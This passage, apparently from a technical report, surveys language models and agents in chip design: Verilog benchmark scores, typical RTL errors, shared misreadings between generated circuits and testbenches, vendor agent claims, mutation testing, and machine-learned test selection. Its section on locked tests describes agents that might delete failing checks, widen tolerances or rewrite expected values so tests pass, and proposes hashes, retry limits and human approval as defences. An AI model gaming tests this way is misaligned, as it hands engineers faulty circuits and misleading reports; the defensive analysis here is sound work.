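| Write code from a specification | 78 | 48% | 44% | 31% |
| Modify existing code | 56 | 45% | 37% | 36% |
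| Improve style, area or speed | 41 | 44% | 32% | 20% |
| Complete partial code | 94 | 34% | 37% | 24% |
| Write test inputs | 68 | 25% | 16% | 21% |
| Write assertions | 68 | 19% | 12% | 13% |
| Write output checks | 53 | 6% | 10% | 5% |
| All of these | 494 | 34% | 29% | 23% |

The models did worst at verification, which includes writing assertions and output checks. An assertion is a rule that the simulator checks as it runs, such as "a request gets a reply within five cycles". Output checks are the part of a testbench used to test whether the circuit is right. Pinckney and colleagues found that the models often failed to write even syntactically valid testbench code. The models also had difficulty building a larger circuit out of existing modules, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet did successfully 24% of the time.

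Comparable scores for newer models are scarce. In May 2026, Wizwand's *Verilog generation on CVDP cid03*, a web page that collects benchmark results, listed pass@1 scores of 44% for GPT-5.5 and 42.8% for Claude Opus 4.7 on writing code from a specification. Both are below the 48% that NVIDIA measured for the much older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The newer models are unlikely to be worse at this task. The two sets of results probably come from different prompts, problem versions or settings, so comparing them doesn't show how much models have improved.

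In the same list, GPT-5.5's pass@5 is 48.7%, less than five points above its pass@1. If each attempt at each problem had an independent 44% chance of passing, pass@5 would be about 94%. GPT-5.5 must therefore be failing the same problems repeatedly, so more attempts would help very little. Some of those problems may be difficult, but others may have an ambiguous prompt or a faulty test that rejects correct code.

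Published scores also tend to omit the hardest tasks. *ChipCraftBrain* (2026), which describes a group of cooperating language model agents, covers 302 of the 783 problems. It leaves out 187 that involve writing testbenches or assertions, because scoring them requires a commercial Cadence simulator. A chip company with a licence for that simulator could run them.

Several 2026 benchmarks come closer to company work. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built ChipBench from 44 realistic modules, many made up of smaller modules, and 89 debugging cases. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.74% on writing the Verilog. *ChiProgramBench* (2026) requires a system to work out what a circuit does by applying signals to its pins and then rebuild it efficiently, as an engineer might when replacing an old, undocumented block. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged between 0.44 and 0.48 on its reward scale, while the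 four other configurations stayed at or below 0.102. Across all six configurations, only 12.0% of attempts worked completely when the system had to discover the circuit's function by itself, and 14.8% when it received guidance. The two leaders must have done better than these overall rates.

Si2, an industry body for chip design standards, has adopted CVDP. Si2's *Summary and Key Improvements in CVDP 1.1.0* describes the June 2026 release, which adds 100 problems from more than 40 open-source projects, with larger circuits and manually inserted bugs. In July, Si2 also opened a public leaderboard. According to Berke (2026), in *Introducing the LBC-bench Leaderboard*, it marks independently verified results.

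### How generated code goes wrong

Many errors come from misreading a specification, often in a detail that looks trivial. Pinckney and colleagues show a model's code for an arithmetic unit with four-bit inputs and an eight-bit output. The specification required the upper four output bits to be zero for every bitwise operation, but the model simply assigned each result to the output. Under Verilog's rules, this code gives the wrong output for NOT but the right one for AND, OR and XOR, although Pinckney and colleagues fault it for all the bitwise operations. If the input to NOT is 0101, Verilog first widens it to 00000101 and then inverts all eight bits, so the circuit outputs 11111010 (250) instead of 00001010 (10).

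Another of their examples is brick sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly comparing neighbours. The model's code updated a counter one cycle late in each pass, so a list of N numbers took N cycles too long to sort. The specification had fixed the number of cycles, so a circuit reading the result at the specified time would read the list before sorting had finished.

Clock and reset mistakes can be harder to see. A specification may require a reset that takes effect immediately, while the generated code checks the reset signal only when the clock ticks. The generated code ends up in the same state as a correct design in a simulation with a running clock and a long reset, but it doesn't reset in a chip whose clock hasn't started.

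Pinckney and colleagues grouped failed answers by cause. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to write code from a specification, the largest group, with 55% of 51 failures, concerned clock domains (parts of a circuit that run on different clocks) and communication protocols. In debugging tasks, the largest group, with 31% of 42 failures, concerned resets and boundary checks. These shares are only a rough guide, because a language model diagnosed the failures and named the groups.

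Some code simulates correctly but synthesises into a circuit that behaves differently. In Verilog, the line `initial count = 0;` sets a register to zero when the simulation begins. Synthesis tools for custom chips generally ignore this line, since a real register has no defined value when the power comes on. A counter that relies on it works in every simulation of the RTL but may start at any value in silicon. Engineers can find this mistake by simulating the synthesised netlist with every register starting at an unknown value.

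A language model that wasn't trained on a private tool may write scripts for it with plausible commands that don't exist. These errors usually do little damage, because the tool rejects the command and the script stops. A valid command that does the wrong thing is worse. One of ChipNeMo's sample scripts counts the storage cells in a rectangle of the chip and includes an option named `hierarchical`. If a model left the option out, the script would probably still run, but it might skip the cells inside smaller blocks and return too low a count. NVIDIA built an interface in which engineers could run each generated script directly in the tool and see how much they had to correct, but an engineer still has to notice that a count is too low.

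Internal documents can also mislead a model that uses them correctly. Suppose an early specification gives a buffer 16 entries and a later one gives it 32. Liu and colleagues removed exact duplicates and files of extreme length, but did little other filtering because they believed most internal data was good. Those filters would keep both specifications. The search program might then retrieve the old one, and the model would confidently answer 16, with a real specification to support it. A team can remove an outdated document from the search index in minutes, but removing it from a trained model requires retraining. Some knowledge is not written down at all, which Tschand and colleagues say includes how teams decide that verification is complete.

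### Why a wrong circuit can pass

A testbench detects an error only if its inputs trigger the error and its checks cover the affected behavior. A testbench that covers AND, OR and XOR but not NOT would pass an arithmetic unit with a faulty NOT operation. One that waits for brick sort to finish and then checks only the order of the numbers would pass a version that sorts correctly but too slowly.

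Engineers often judge a testbench by its coverage, the share of the code that the simulation exercises. But code can run without the testbench checking its result. A stricter test is to plant bugs in a correct circuit and count how many the testbench catches. *DVBench* (2026) reports both measures for testbenches written by Claude Opus 5.5. On one task, the testbench reached 100% coverage of lines, conditions, branches and signal changes but caught only 80% of the planted bugs. On seven other tasks, the testbenches caught every planted bug, which suggests that the 6% score for output checks in 2025 is a poor guide to current models.

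The share of generated tests that pass is even less informative. In *AgentDV* (2026), for one circuit, 73% of the tests the model Qwen wrote passed, compared with 36% of Claude's, but Claude's tests exercised more of the circuit's behaviour.

A weak testbench inflates the score of whatever it tests. If a share p of attempts is correct and the testbench misses a share m of the wrong ones, the measured pass rate is

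measured pass rate = p + (1 − p) × m

If 44% of the generated circuits are correct (p) and the tests miss 20% of the faulty ones (m), the measured pass rate is about 55%, and one in five of the circuits that pass is wrong. The 20% is only an illustration, because planted bugs may be easier or harder to catch than a model's own mistakes. *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* (2026) describes a benchmark called VeriThoughts that replaces simulation with formal equivalence checking against a reference design. This prevents faulty circuits from passing on problems that have a correct reference.

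A model can also pass because it has seen the answer. Earlier benchmarks took many of their problems from public code, which language models train on. NVIDIA had engineers write new problems partly for this reason, but CVDP has been public since June 2025, and newer models may have trained on it. Their low pass@5 scores suggest that they have not memorised most of it. The open-source problems added in 2026 carry another risk, because if somebody inserts a bug into a public circuit, the correct version is still online, and a model could reproduce it from memory without finding the bug. A team can test for memorisation by renaming signals, changing widths and checking whether the score drops.

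Reference answers and tests contain mistakes too. NVIDIA's engineers originally wrote 1,313 problems. For each one, the team checked that the reference solution passed the tests and that the unfinished starting code failed them. Seventy-eight problems, or 6%, failed this check and were removed. Some of their tests would have rejected correct code, and others would have accepted the starting code unchanged. This check can't detect a misunderstanding shared by the reference solution and the tests, so a language model then judged whether each prompt was clear and matched its solution, which led to the removal of another 452 problems.

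Before this filtering, average scores on the single-prompt problems were about three points lower. Flawed problems had probably made the models look slightly worse than they were, although the judging model may also have removed some problems that were merely hard for language models.

Scores can also be unreliable when a language model is the judge, because it may favor its own answers. CVDP includes questions about existing code, and the team used OpenAI's o4-mini to score the answers. o4-mini gave its own answers the highest score on questions about RTL and the joint highest on questions about testbenches. Those answers may have been the best, but the result would have been more convincing with a judge from a different developer.

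### What a company has to measure itself

Scores on public benchmarks may not rank models in the right order for a particular company. Further training on NVIDIA's files raised the largest LLaMA 2 model's score on multiple-choice questions about the company's designs from 52.3% to 76.6%, but lowered its score on the human-written problems in VerilogEval from 30.8% to 27.6%. A team that chose between the two versions by their scores on those problems would have kept the original and missed most of the benefit of the further training.

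The cause is distribution shift. *From Predict to Generate* (2026), a survey of generative AI in chip design, describes public RTL collections as small and narrow in style, and finds that reported accuracy depends on the benchmark. A company's code has its own naming rules, reset conventions and libraries of approved blocks. CVDP also gives the model only the files a task needs, whereas an engineer's request may involve a repository with thousands of files, some obsolete.

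A company can build a more relevant test from tasks that its engineers have recently finished, using their final code as the reference. If it trains a model on its own repository, the test has to come from projects that began after it collected the training data. Otherwise the model may reproduce code from its training data. The same kind of leak inflates the measured accuracy of layout predictors when their developers split the data at random. Before using the test, the company should also plant bugs in the test circuits to find out how many its testbenches miss.

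Pass rates are less certain when measured on fewer tasks. With 25 tasks, as in NVIDIA's hard sets, a measured pass rate near 50% is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way, compared with about 10 points for 100 tasks. Scores for different jobs need to be reported separately, because a model that writes good scripts may still write poor assertions, and an average would not show the difference.

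How high a model's score must be depends on how engineers will use its output. Leon Stok of IBM, one of the experts whose views Xu and colleagues collected, thinks language models are already useful for answering questions about tools and sorting through long reports, but too imprecise for signoff. An engineer can try a doubtful script on a copy of the design and discard it if the result looks wrong. But code that goes into the chip needs a testbench based on a reading of the specification that is independent of the model's.

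## Agents that write a circuit and its tests

In 2026, Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens EDA, the companies that dominate chip design software, each launched products that write a circuit and its testbench and keep revising until the tests pass. Each product is an agent, meaning a language model that a program calls repeatedly and that can run design tools between calls. A trustworthy testbench needs an independent reading of the specification, which such an agent lacks unless somebody adds one.

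### Propose, simulate, revise

Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* describes essentially the same loop in all three products. The language model proposes something, such as a block of RTL or a new test. An established tool then checks it, which may be a simulator such as Cadence's Xcelium, a formal prover such as Jasper, or a layout checker such as Siemens's Calibre. The model receives the result, revises its proposal and tries again.

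In Synopsys's AgentEngineer, a top-level agent plans the work and gives limited tasks to smaller agents. When a test fails, one of these smaller agents reads the logs, groups errors that seem related, forms a hypothesis about the cause and inspects the recorded signals to confirm it. The agent then edits the RTL, checks that the bug is gone and lists its fixes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*. Engineers set where the run stops for their approval.

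Cadence's ChipStack covers the early stages, from specification to verified RTL. Siemens's Fuse has a wider scope. Siemens (2026) describes it as a single layer that coordinates tools from RTL generation to circuit board design.

Several chip companies are using these agents on their own designs. Cadence lists Altera, NVIDIA, Qualcomm and Tenstorrent as early users of ChipStack. According to ETN's *AI-agentti vie suunnittelun RTL-tasolta valmiiksi piiriksi*, Fujitsu has used AgentEngineer for writing RTL, Intel for debugging, MediaTek for analogue circuits, and AheadComputing for the steps from RTL to signoff. Synopsys counts more than 50 customer projects with AgentEngineer and plans to make it generally available by the end of 2026. In November, Renesas announced a collaboration with another supplier, ChipAgents, according to a headline listed with Design & Reuse's *Inside Synopsys’ AgentEngineer*.

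Customers can often choose the language model, including one they have fine-tuned. The latest ChipStack runs on NVIDIA's Nemotron models, so NVIDIA's engineers who use it are using their own company's model inside a bought product.

### What the speed figures measure

| Task | Claimed gain | Compared with | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round of RTL validation, ChipStack at NVIDIA | Over 40 times faster | A typical five-week round | Not stated |
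| Verification "in some areas", ChipStack | About 10 times less effort | Altera's earlier effort | Altera |
| Reaching validated RTL, AgentEngineer | Up to 50 times faster, 20% more coverage | Synopsys's own flow without the agent | Synopsys |
| Specification to verified RTL, Synopsys | 2 times faster, up to 5 in select cases | A team working four to six months | Synopsys |
| Writing RTL, AgentEngineer | 10% to 30% more productive | Engineers' usual way of working | Fujitsu |

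Tenstorrent also reported up to four times faster formal verification after a three-month evaluation, according to ETN's *Cadence tuo tekoälyagentit sirujen suunnitteluun*. All of these figures come from vendors or their customers. AMD, the only evaluator that Synopsys named in July, has endorsed the product without publishing any analysis.

The 40-fold figure may be a forecast, since the announcement that Express Computer carried uses the future tense (each NVIDIA engineer "will use" the agents). Part of the gain could also come from running the agents continuously. An engineer works about 200 of the 840 hours in five weeks, so an agent working at the same speed without stopping would finish about four times sooner.

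Synopsys's two figures can be consistent because they cover different amounts of work. In the Siemens EDA survey, verification took 49% of project time on average. If an agent made verification 50 times faster and nothing else changed, the project would take 0.51 + 0.49/50 = 0.52 of its former time, making it about 1.9 times faster. That is close to the twofold gain Synopsys claims for the longer job.

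Coverage is the only measure of quality in the table, and it is weak evidence of what the tests check. The table doesn't include escapes, the bugs that testing misses. Synopsys (2026) doesn't specify whether the 20% gain is relative or in percentage points. Coverage cannot exceed 100%, so either way the flow without the agent reached at most 83% coverage, which most teams would not regard as finished.

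### What "Level 5" means

Cadence and Synopsys also rate their agents' autonomy, each on its own five-level scale, while Siemens doesn't number its levels. Cadence's scale rises from optimisation tools through conversational assistants, complex reasoning and agentic workflows to full autonomy, which Cadence defines as going from specification to verification with minimal human intervention. According to Synopsys' *How AgentEngineer™ Technology Will Transform Engineering Workflows*, L2 on its scale is single agents doing single steps, L3 is several agents doing complex tasks, L4 is adaptive planning of the workflow, and L5 is autonomous decisions.

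In June 2026, Cadence announced that ChipStack had reached Level 5. But Rob Knoth, a senior director at Cadence, told Tom's Hardware that the demonstration was "bounded Level 5 in one domain" and that most of the company's agent technology was at an advanced Level 4. Synopsys also claims Level 5, though its product manager Anand Thiruvengadam describes this as carrying out a complex workflow within limits set by people, who still approve the crucial steps.

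These levels describe how much an agent does without help. A team can't infer from them how often the result is wrong, and can infer little about the design of whole chips. NVIDIA's chief scientist, Bill Dally, said that moving a cell library to a new process used to take eight engineers ten months and took one night with AI. He added that NVIDIA was still "a long way" from having AI design a new GPU from start to finish.

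### The same misreading in both files

Suppose a specification for a network chip states that each packet starts with an eight-byte header, and that a length field gives the number of bytes after the header. An agent misreads this and takes the length to include the header, so its circuit stops eight bytes too early on real packets. But the agent's testbench builds its packets from the same misreading, adding eight to every length field, so every test passes. The simulator is working correctly, because it only compares the circuit's outputs with the expected outputs in the testbench.

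This error is easier to make because the products cover both jobs. Synopsys' *Long-Horizon Domain-Specific Agents Across Silicon to Systems* includes interpreting the specification, generating RTL, planning the tests and creating the testbench in one agent's workflow. A vendor could still use different models to write the circuit and the tests.

This example uses illustrative rates to show how much independence matters. A specification has 200 requirements, and an agent misreads 10% of them when it writes the circuit. The test writer also misreads 10%. In the first case below, the test writer's mistakes are unrelated to the agent's. In the second, the test writer repeats 80% of the agent's misreadings, as might happen if the same model did both jobs.

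| Requirements out of 200 | Independent test writer | Test writer who repeats 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit wrong, tests wrong in the same way | At most 2 | 16 |
| Circuit wrong, tests fail | At least 18 | 4 |
| Circuit right, tests fail | 18 | 4 |
| Circuit right, tests pass | 162 | 176 |

With an independent test writer, at most 1% of requirements get through with matching errors in the circuit and its test. The share could be lower, because two people can misread the same sentence differently, and then the test fails. With a dependent test writer, 8% get through. Yet the dependent writer's project looks healthier from outside, because it has eight test failures to resolve instead of about 36. A company that judged agents by how quickly they reached a clean test run would prefer that project.

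Independence also helps only if somebody resolves the test failures correctly. If the agent always edits the circuit until the tests pass, the finished circuit follows the test writer's reading of every requirement, including the 20 that the test writer misread, and the error rate is 10% again. To get it down to 1%, somebody has to check each failure against the specification and decide whether the circuit or the test is wrong.

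### Checking against something the agent did not write

A processor is convenient to check independently because trusted software already exists that computes what each instruction should do. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reports that an agent from the startup Verkor took a small processor from specification to layout in 12 hours. The agent received Spike, a standard simulator for the open instruction set RISC-V, and a 219-word specification for a RISC-V processor. It checked its circuit by running test programs and comparing the register values and memory accesses with Spike's.

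In one mismatch, a program jumped to a new address, and Spike's next write went to register 2 while the circuit's went to register 5. The agent searched the recorded signals and found that the processor had already fetched the instruction after the jump and failed to discard it. The expected value came from Spike, so it didn't depend on the agent's understanding of jumps.

Spike checks the results of instructions but not how long they take. When the specification left out a limit on the average number of clock cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a processor that was much slower on branches. With the limit included, the agent added a cycle counter to its testbench. The final design reached 1.48 GHz, short of the specified 1.6 GHz. It used an academic model of a 7 nm process, and nobody had manufactured it when Kundu described it in *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V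 CPU from scratch*.

Some people in the industry objected that the language models might have seen open RISC-V designs in training. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026), in *Design Conductor 2.0*, call this objection specious. But it matters to a company whose next chip has no public equivalent, even though it doesn't affect whether the processor is correct, which was tested with Spike. One of the later system's four designs is better evidence against the objection, because it accelerates a compression method for language models that Google had announced only in March 2026, and Verkor knew of no existing hardware for it.

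Three of the four designs had an outside reference:

| Design | Reference | Extent of the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption core | Python cryptography library | Published test cases and about 100,000 random inputs |
| Floating-point adder | NumPy, a numerical library | 918,000 test inputs |
| Language model accelerator | Python version of the method | All 36 layers of a small model, 64 tokens of context |
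| Network switch with a new adding function | None named | About 23,000 packets |

These tests still cover very few of the inputs the circuits could receive. The adder takes two 32-bit numbers, so it has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible input pairs. A formal proof would be stronger than these tests where a solver can finish one. Verkor lacked the servers to simulate the accelerator with a context of 32,000 tokens, so a rounding error that builds up over a long text might have gone unnoticed.

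The accelerator also rounds numbers differently from its reference, which makes a mismatch harder to interpret. The agent had to trace each discrepancy to its cause. Most came from acceptable reductions in precision, but one came from a bug in the unit that computes exponentials. A team that just allows for small differences may overlook such a bug.

Krishna and colleagues work for the company that makes the agent. Itoh and Kadomoto (2026) give an account from outside the industry in *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation*, although they did not test a commercial product. At the University of Tokyo, they supervised agents that turned a very simple processor into one that starts up to three instructions at once and runs them out of order. For each completed instruction, the tests compared the circuit with a separate Python model. The finished design ran on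 an FPGA. On CoreMark, a standard processor benchmark, it scored 12% more per megahertz than the best published open design in their comparison, but it used more than twice as much logic.

Their most useful result concerns a change that slowed the processor, though it still computed correctly. The agents had improved its predictions of which instructions would come next. The new version needed fewer clock cycles in a test of ten CoreMark iterations, but 9.98% more over 8,000 iterations on the FPGA. A detailed simulation showed that it ran 2.62% faster until iteration 237 and then became permanently slower.

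The cause was a second predictor, which determines when an instruction that reads memory must wait for earlier writes. After one mistake, this predictor stored a value that made the instruction wait every time. The instruction never ran too early again, so nothing triggered a correction to the value. The agents fixed the problem by clearing the entry instead of storing that value.

A short test would have led the team to accept the slower design. The long run took 24.5 minutes on the FPGA, including placing and routing the circuit, and 3.9 hours in simulation. An in-house team therefore has time to run a long hardware test on each serious candidate, though not on every idea. Of the 29 versions recorded for three of the changes, only two reached the board.

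Performance claims should also be checked on programs that the agent has not optimised for. Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* that a processor named Frostbite achieved 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simpler core in tests before manufacture. On the 15 programs without AI tuning, the advantage was about a sixth smaller, though still large, at 3.83 times.

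Many blocks have no equivalent of Spike. In *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification*, Mohammed (2025) instead had an engineer guide the agent, especially during debugging and synthesis, as it wrote both the code and the tests for two simple processors. A second language model could write the tests, but two models trained on similar text may misread the same sentence in the same way. Published measurements of how often this happens in circuit design are hard to find.

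In the panel paper by Xu and colleagues, Rolf Drechsler argues that formal verification remains indispensable because even a 0.1% error rate could be catastrophic in safety-critical chips. But a proof shows only that the circuit has the properties somebody wrote down. If the agent used the same wrong length in both the circuit and the property for the length field, the proof would still succeed.

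### Planting bugs to test the tests

Mutation testing is a systematic form of the bug planting that DVBench used to grade testbenches. A program makes many copies of a circuit that passes its tests and plants one small bug in each, such as changing "less than" to "less than or equal", swapping an AND for an OR, or removing a reset. It then runs the testbench on every copy and counts how many fail at least one test.

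mutation score = bugs caught / (bugs planted − harmless changes)

Some changes are harmless because they never affect an output. In the one-bit adder described earlier, replacing XOR with OR in the carry does not change any output, so no test could catch it. Formal equivalence checking can find such cases, which are excluded from the score. If a program plants 100 bugs, of which five are harmless, and the tests catch 76, the score is 76/95, or 80%.

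The planted bugs that the tests miss are more useful than the score, since each one points to behaviour that no test checks. They also reveal weaknesses that coverage does not show, as they did in DVBench. An agent can use the missed bugs to write better tests, provided that a person or a separate program chooses which bugs to plant. Otherwise the agent could raise its score by planting bugs that are easy to catch.

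However, mutation testing can't detect a misreading that the circuit and its tests share. In the packet example, each planted bug makes the circuit depart from the agent's wrong interpretation, so the tests may catch every one and score 100% even though the circuit cuts off every real packet. If the agent overlooked a requirement altogether, the circuit has no code for it, so there is nowhere to plant a bug and nothing for a coverage report to list as unused.

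A company can measure shared errors with blocks that its engineers have already finished and tested. The agent gets only the specification and writes its own circuit and tests. The company then runs its trusted tests on every circuit that passed the agent's tests. If 50 circuits pass the agent's tests and four of them fail the trusted ones, the estimated escape rate is 8%. With so few circuits, the true rate could be from about 2% to 19%, but that range is still more informative than a speed figure. The blocks must be newer than the model's training data, and the agent must have no access to the trusted tests.

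### Locked tests and human approval

An agent told to make the tests pass may weaken them instead of fixing the circuit, for example by deleting a failing check, widening a tolerance or changing the expected value to whatever the circuit produces. To prevent this, a team can make the tests read-only and record a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. Itoh and Kadomoto kept frozen copies of each candidate's RTL and test software, along with hashes and the decision to accept or reject the candidate. Final acceptance required the same output from a full simulation and two separate runs on the board.

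When tests are locked, an agent may break a correct circuit to pass a faulty test. The agent therefore needs a way to dispute a test, and someone other than the agent has to resolve the dispute.

Even a locked test becomes weaker if the agent can retry indefinitely. Suppose each wrong repair has a 2% chance of passing by luck. After 50 wrong attempts, the chance that at least one has passed is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A team can limit the number of attempts, or keep a second set of tests hidden from the agent and run it once at the end. Tom's Hardware notes that no vendor has yet described when its agents stop retrying or call an engineer. The vendors' performance figures also omit how often an agent passes a check without meeting the requirement.

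The remaining safeguard is human approval. Synopsys expects engineers to shift from making decisions to checking them at set points, and suggests that teams intervene less as their confidence grows. This seems risky if the confidence comes from passing tests, because a circuit and its tests can both reflect the same misreading of the specification, and the tests will still pass. A team would have better grounds for removing a checkpoint if it had used trusted tests to measure how often faulty circuits pass the agents' own tests.

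Reviewers also have limited time. Krishna and colleagues found that human review was the main bottleneck for their second system, which spent about 80 hours on the accelerator. In Tokyo, the records for the three changes the team kept include 11 messages from the human to the coordinating agent, 24 reviews by that agent, and 115 simulations. One person could not have checked all that work in detail.

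Having people review the agent's interpretation before it writes any code would probably help. For the network chip, the agent could list each requirement with an example, such as a packet with 100 bytes after the header and the value of its length field. An engineer who knows the specification would see 108 instead of 100 and correct it in a minute, whereas the same error is hard to spot in thousands of lines of Verilog. If the engineer caught half of the 20 misreadings in the earlier example, the matching errors would fall from 16 to about eight. An independent test writer would leave at most two, but writing a full testbench takes much longer than reading a list. For the most important functions, Krishna and colleagues similarly suggest that the team do more of the verification work first and give the agent an integration test to build against.

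## Choosing which tests to run

A company may have more trusted tests than its machines can run after every code change. Facebook, now Meta, had this problem with its mobile apps, so it trained a model on its own test records to decide which tests each change had to pass. Facebook's 2018 paper *Predictive test selection* reports that the system had already been in use for more than a year. Later systems at Google, BMW and elsewhere work in much the same way.

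### From a code change to a list of tests

Facebook's engineers all work from one shared version of the code. Before a change is added, tests check it for regressions, which are failures in things that used to work. The build system records how pieces of code depend on each other, so a program can list every test that a change might affect. For the mobile apps, this list held as many as a quarter of all tests on average, because many products share a few low-level libraries.

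The model shortens the list by giving each test a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to fail on a given change. Its inputs, called features, are numbers describing the change and the test's past. *Targeted Test Selection Approach in Continuous Integration* (Plyusnin, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) reports that Facebook's features included the test's earlier results, how often the changed files had been edited and by how many people, and how many dependency steps separated the test from the nearest changed file. The training label for each pairing of a change with a test is whether the test failed on that change. The learning algorithm, gradient-boosted decision trees, builds a series of small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones.

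The system runs only the tests that score above a threshold. If a change affects four tests with scores of 0.40, 0.08, 0.01 and 0.002, a threshold of 0.05 runs two of them and a threshold of 0.005 runs three. Facebook calibrated its selection by measuring how accuracy depended on the number of tests allowed, using recent changes that the model had not trained on. The small risks of skipping individual tests add up. If the system skips 1,000 tests, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, the chance that at least one would have failed is about 10%.

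In production, Facebook ran a third of the affected tests and halved the cost of testing. The selected tests had to include over 95% of individual test failures and catch over 99.9% of faulty changes. The second figure is higher because a bug often breaks several tests, and one failure is enough to stop the change. If the model has an independent 5% chance of missing each failing test, a bug that breaks three tests gets through about once in 8,000 cases, while a bug that breaks only one gets through once in 20. Code that few tests cover may therefore be much less protected than the 99.9% average suggests.

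Facebook was still using the method in 2020. *What It Would Take to Use Mutation Testing in Industry* (2020) gives at least a 99% chance of selecting a test that would have detected a regression. A 99% rate would allow ten times as many misses as the earlier figure.

### Failures that have nothing to do with the change

A flaky test can fail even when the code is correct, for example because a server did not respond. Jungwirth, Nömmer and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Test Optimization Without Historical Failure Data*, cite estimates that flaky tests cause up to 84% of the cases at Google where a passing test starts to fail. In their analysis of JabRef, an open-source program, over 90% of 1,065 test failures were flaky.

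Flaky tests corrupt the labels used to train test-selection models. Suppose a flaky test fails in 2% of its runs, whatever the code change. In 10,000 runs it fails about 200 times, while a reliable test fails five times, each time because of a real bug. A model trained on the raw results learns to favour the flaky test. Its measured accuracy may even rise, because each flaky failure it predicts counts as a correct prediction.

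When Facebook collected training data, it retried failed tests many times to separate failures that recurred from those that didn't. If a test has a 2% chance of failing on each run and the runs are independent, three retries would all fail only once in 125,000 cases. But runs often aren't independent, because a server outage can last through all three retries. Google's build system stores the results of failed build steps, so an immediate rerun returns the same failure.

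Jungwirth and colleagues measured the damage from flaky tests by randomly flipping some of the training labels for three large projects, including BMW's automated driving software. With 10% of labels flipped, the models trained on test failures ranked tests significantly worse on all three projects. Real flakiness is concentrated in particular tests, so random flips imitate it only roughly.

They also tried a label that flaky runs cannot affect, which counts a test as relevant to a piece of code if developers edited both in the same commit (a recorded set of changes). Models trained on these labels averaged 0.88, compared with about 0.96 for models trained on carefully cleaned failure records. On this scale, a random order scores about 0.5 and an order with every failing test near the front scores close to 1. The new label is less suited to BMW's acceptance tests, which enforce fixed requirements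 on safety-critical software. These tests hardly ever change, so the version history contains few examples linking them to code. When the researchers included these tests, the model trained on failures did significantly better.

### What the newer systems catch

| System | Share selected | What the selection catches | When the remaining tests run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | A third of affected tests | At least one failure for over 99.9% of faulty changes | Before release |
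| Google, 2025 | 25% of builds and tests | 85% of breakages | In the next full cycle |
| T-Technologies, 2025, wider setting | 15% of tests | 95% of failing tests | At night |
| T-Technologies, 2025, as deployed | 0.8% of tests | 26% of failing tests | At night |

The last column explains why such different catch rates can all be acceptable. Kondareddy, Azad and colleagues (2025), in *Speculative Testing at Google with Transition Prediction*, describe a model that runs likely failures early, in a small extra cycle about every 20 minutes. The median time to find a newly broken build or test fell from 107 minutes to 37. Google's full cycles continue, so a breakage that the model misses appears about as late as it would have without the model. (For checks before a change is submitted, Google also uses machine learning to select tests.)

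*Practical Pipeline-Aware Regression Test Optimization for Continuous Integration* (Schwendner, Knoche and colleagues, 2025) reports that a similar system at BMW selected 87% of the tests relevant to developers in half the usual running time, and over 99% within five cycles.

T-Technologies, the group behind T-Bank, tests the user interface of a mobile app. Plyusnin and colleagues give the 15% setting in their summary, but the deployed system runs at most 50 tests per commit, about 0.8% of the total. This cuts the pipeline from 202 minutes to about seven. The system catches about 26% of failing tests and leaves the rest to the nightly run. It probably stops a higher share of faulty changes, for the same reason as at Facebook.

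On recorded data, the 0.8% setting had caught 60% of failing tests. The drop may be due to distribution shift, because the model is trained on each day's combined changes but is applied to single commits. The deployed system also skips tests in modules that seem unrelated to the change. The company's comparison with its previous tool is hard to trust, because that tool reportedly ran 43% of the tests and caught 21% of the failures, which is worse than choosing 43% at random.

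Meta has since published *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes using a model to add tests. The model picks out risky code changes, and language models then write tests meant to fail if a change contains a bug. The team contacted engineers about 41 suspicious failures. Eight were real bugs, and four of those would have caused serious failures. Using a model this way carries less risk than letting one skip tests, because a change the risk model overlooks still gets its ordinary tests.

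### Why a missed fault leaves no trace

A test selector's mistakes are harder to notice than a routability model's, because the router exposes crowded areas that the model overlooked. If the selector skips the one test that would have failed, every selected test passes and the change looks sound. A later full run may find the fault, but by then other engineers may have built on the faulty code. Without a full run, the fault stays until a user encounters it, and even then nobody may connect it to the skipped test.

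Skipping tests also leaves gaps in the training data, because a test that doesn't run produces no label. In the three projects that Jungwirth and colleagues studied, 39% of failing tests had no recorded earlier failure. A model that relies on past failures will tend to rank such a test low. If the company runs only the tests the model ranks highly, this test never runs, so no failure is recorded and the next version of the model ranks it low again. The company therefore needs full runs for retraining as well as for finding bugs.

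### Counting escapes

The remedy is to run the skipped tests later, either for every change or for a random sample. The sample must be random because engineers would probably pick changes they already suspect. A skipped test reveals an escape if it fails repeatedly on the new code but passes on the version just before the change. The team counts the escapes, looks for what they have in common, and adds the results to the training data.

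Suppose a team fully tests 300 randomly chosen changes and finds no escape. The true escape rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the probability of seeing none in n changes is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For n = 300, the bound is 0.99%. To reach a bound of 0.1%, the team needs 2,995 changes without an escape, or about 4,700 in total if it finds one escape.

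These are rates among all changes, most of which contain no fault. Facebook's 99.9% refers only to faulty changes, which is much harder to confirm. If 5% of changes are faulty, a sample of 300 contains about 15 faulty ones. If the model catches all 15, the team can conclude, at the same 95% confidence, only that it misses fewer than about 18% of faulty changes. To support a catch rate of 99.9%, the team would need about 3,000 faulty changes, or about 60,000 changes in all.

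Google's engineers faced the same difficulty with a different check, a program that confirms which code change broke a build. They reviewed more than 250 of its conclusions by hand and found two errors. Kondareddy and colleagues estimate that measuring its accuracy properly would take at least 5,000 manual reviews.

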